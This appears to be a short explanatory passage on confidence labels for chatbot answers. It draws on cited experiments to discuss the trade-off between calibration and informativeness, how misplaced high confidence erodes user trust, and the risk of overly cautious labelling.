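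Confidence percentages need to be informative as well as calibrated. A chatbot that was right 80% of the time and marked every answer "80% confident" would be perfectly calibrated, but users wouldn't know which answers to check. A better signal seems possible, since Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than people could. Blanchard and colleagues also cite evidence that matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy. Developers would have to retest the labels whenever they changed the model, and test them separately for different kinds of question.

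Labelling a wrong answer as high-confidence can also reduce users' trust in a chatbot. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust fell most when this happened. The researchers therefore suggest that developers err on the side of caution. But if a chatbot marked nearly every answer as doubtful, its labels would work like a general warning, and users might reject good answers along with bad ones.
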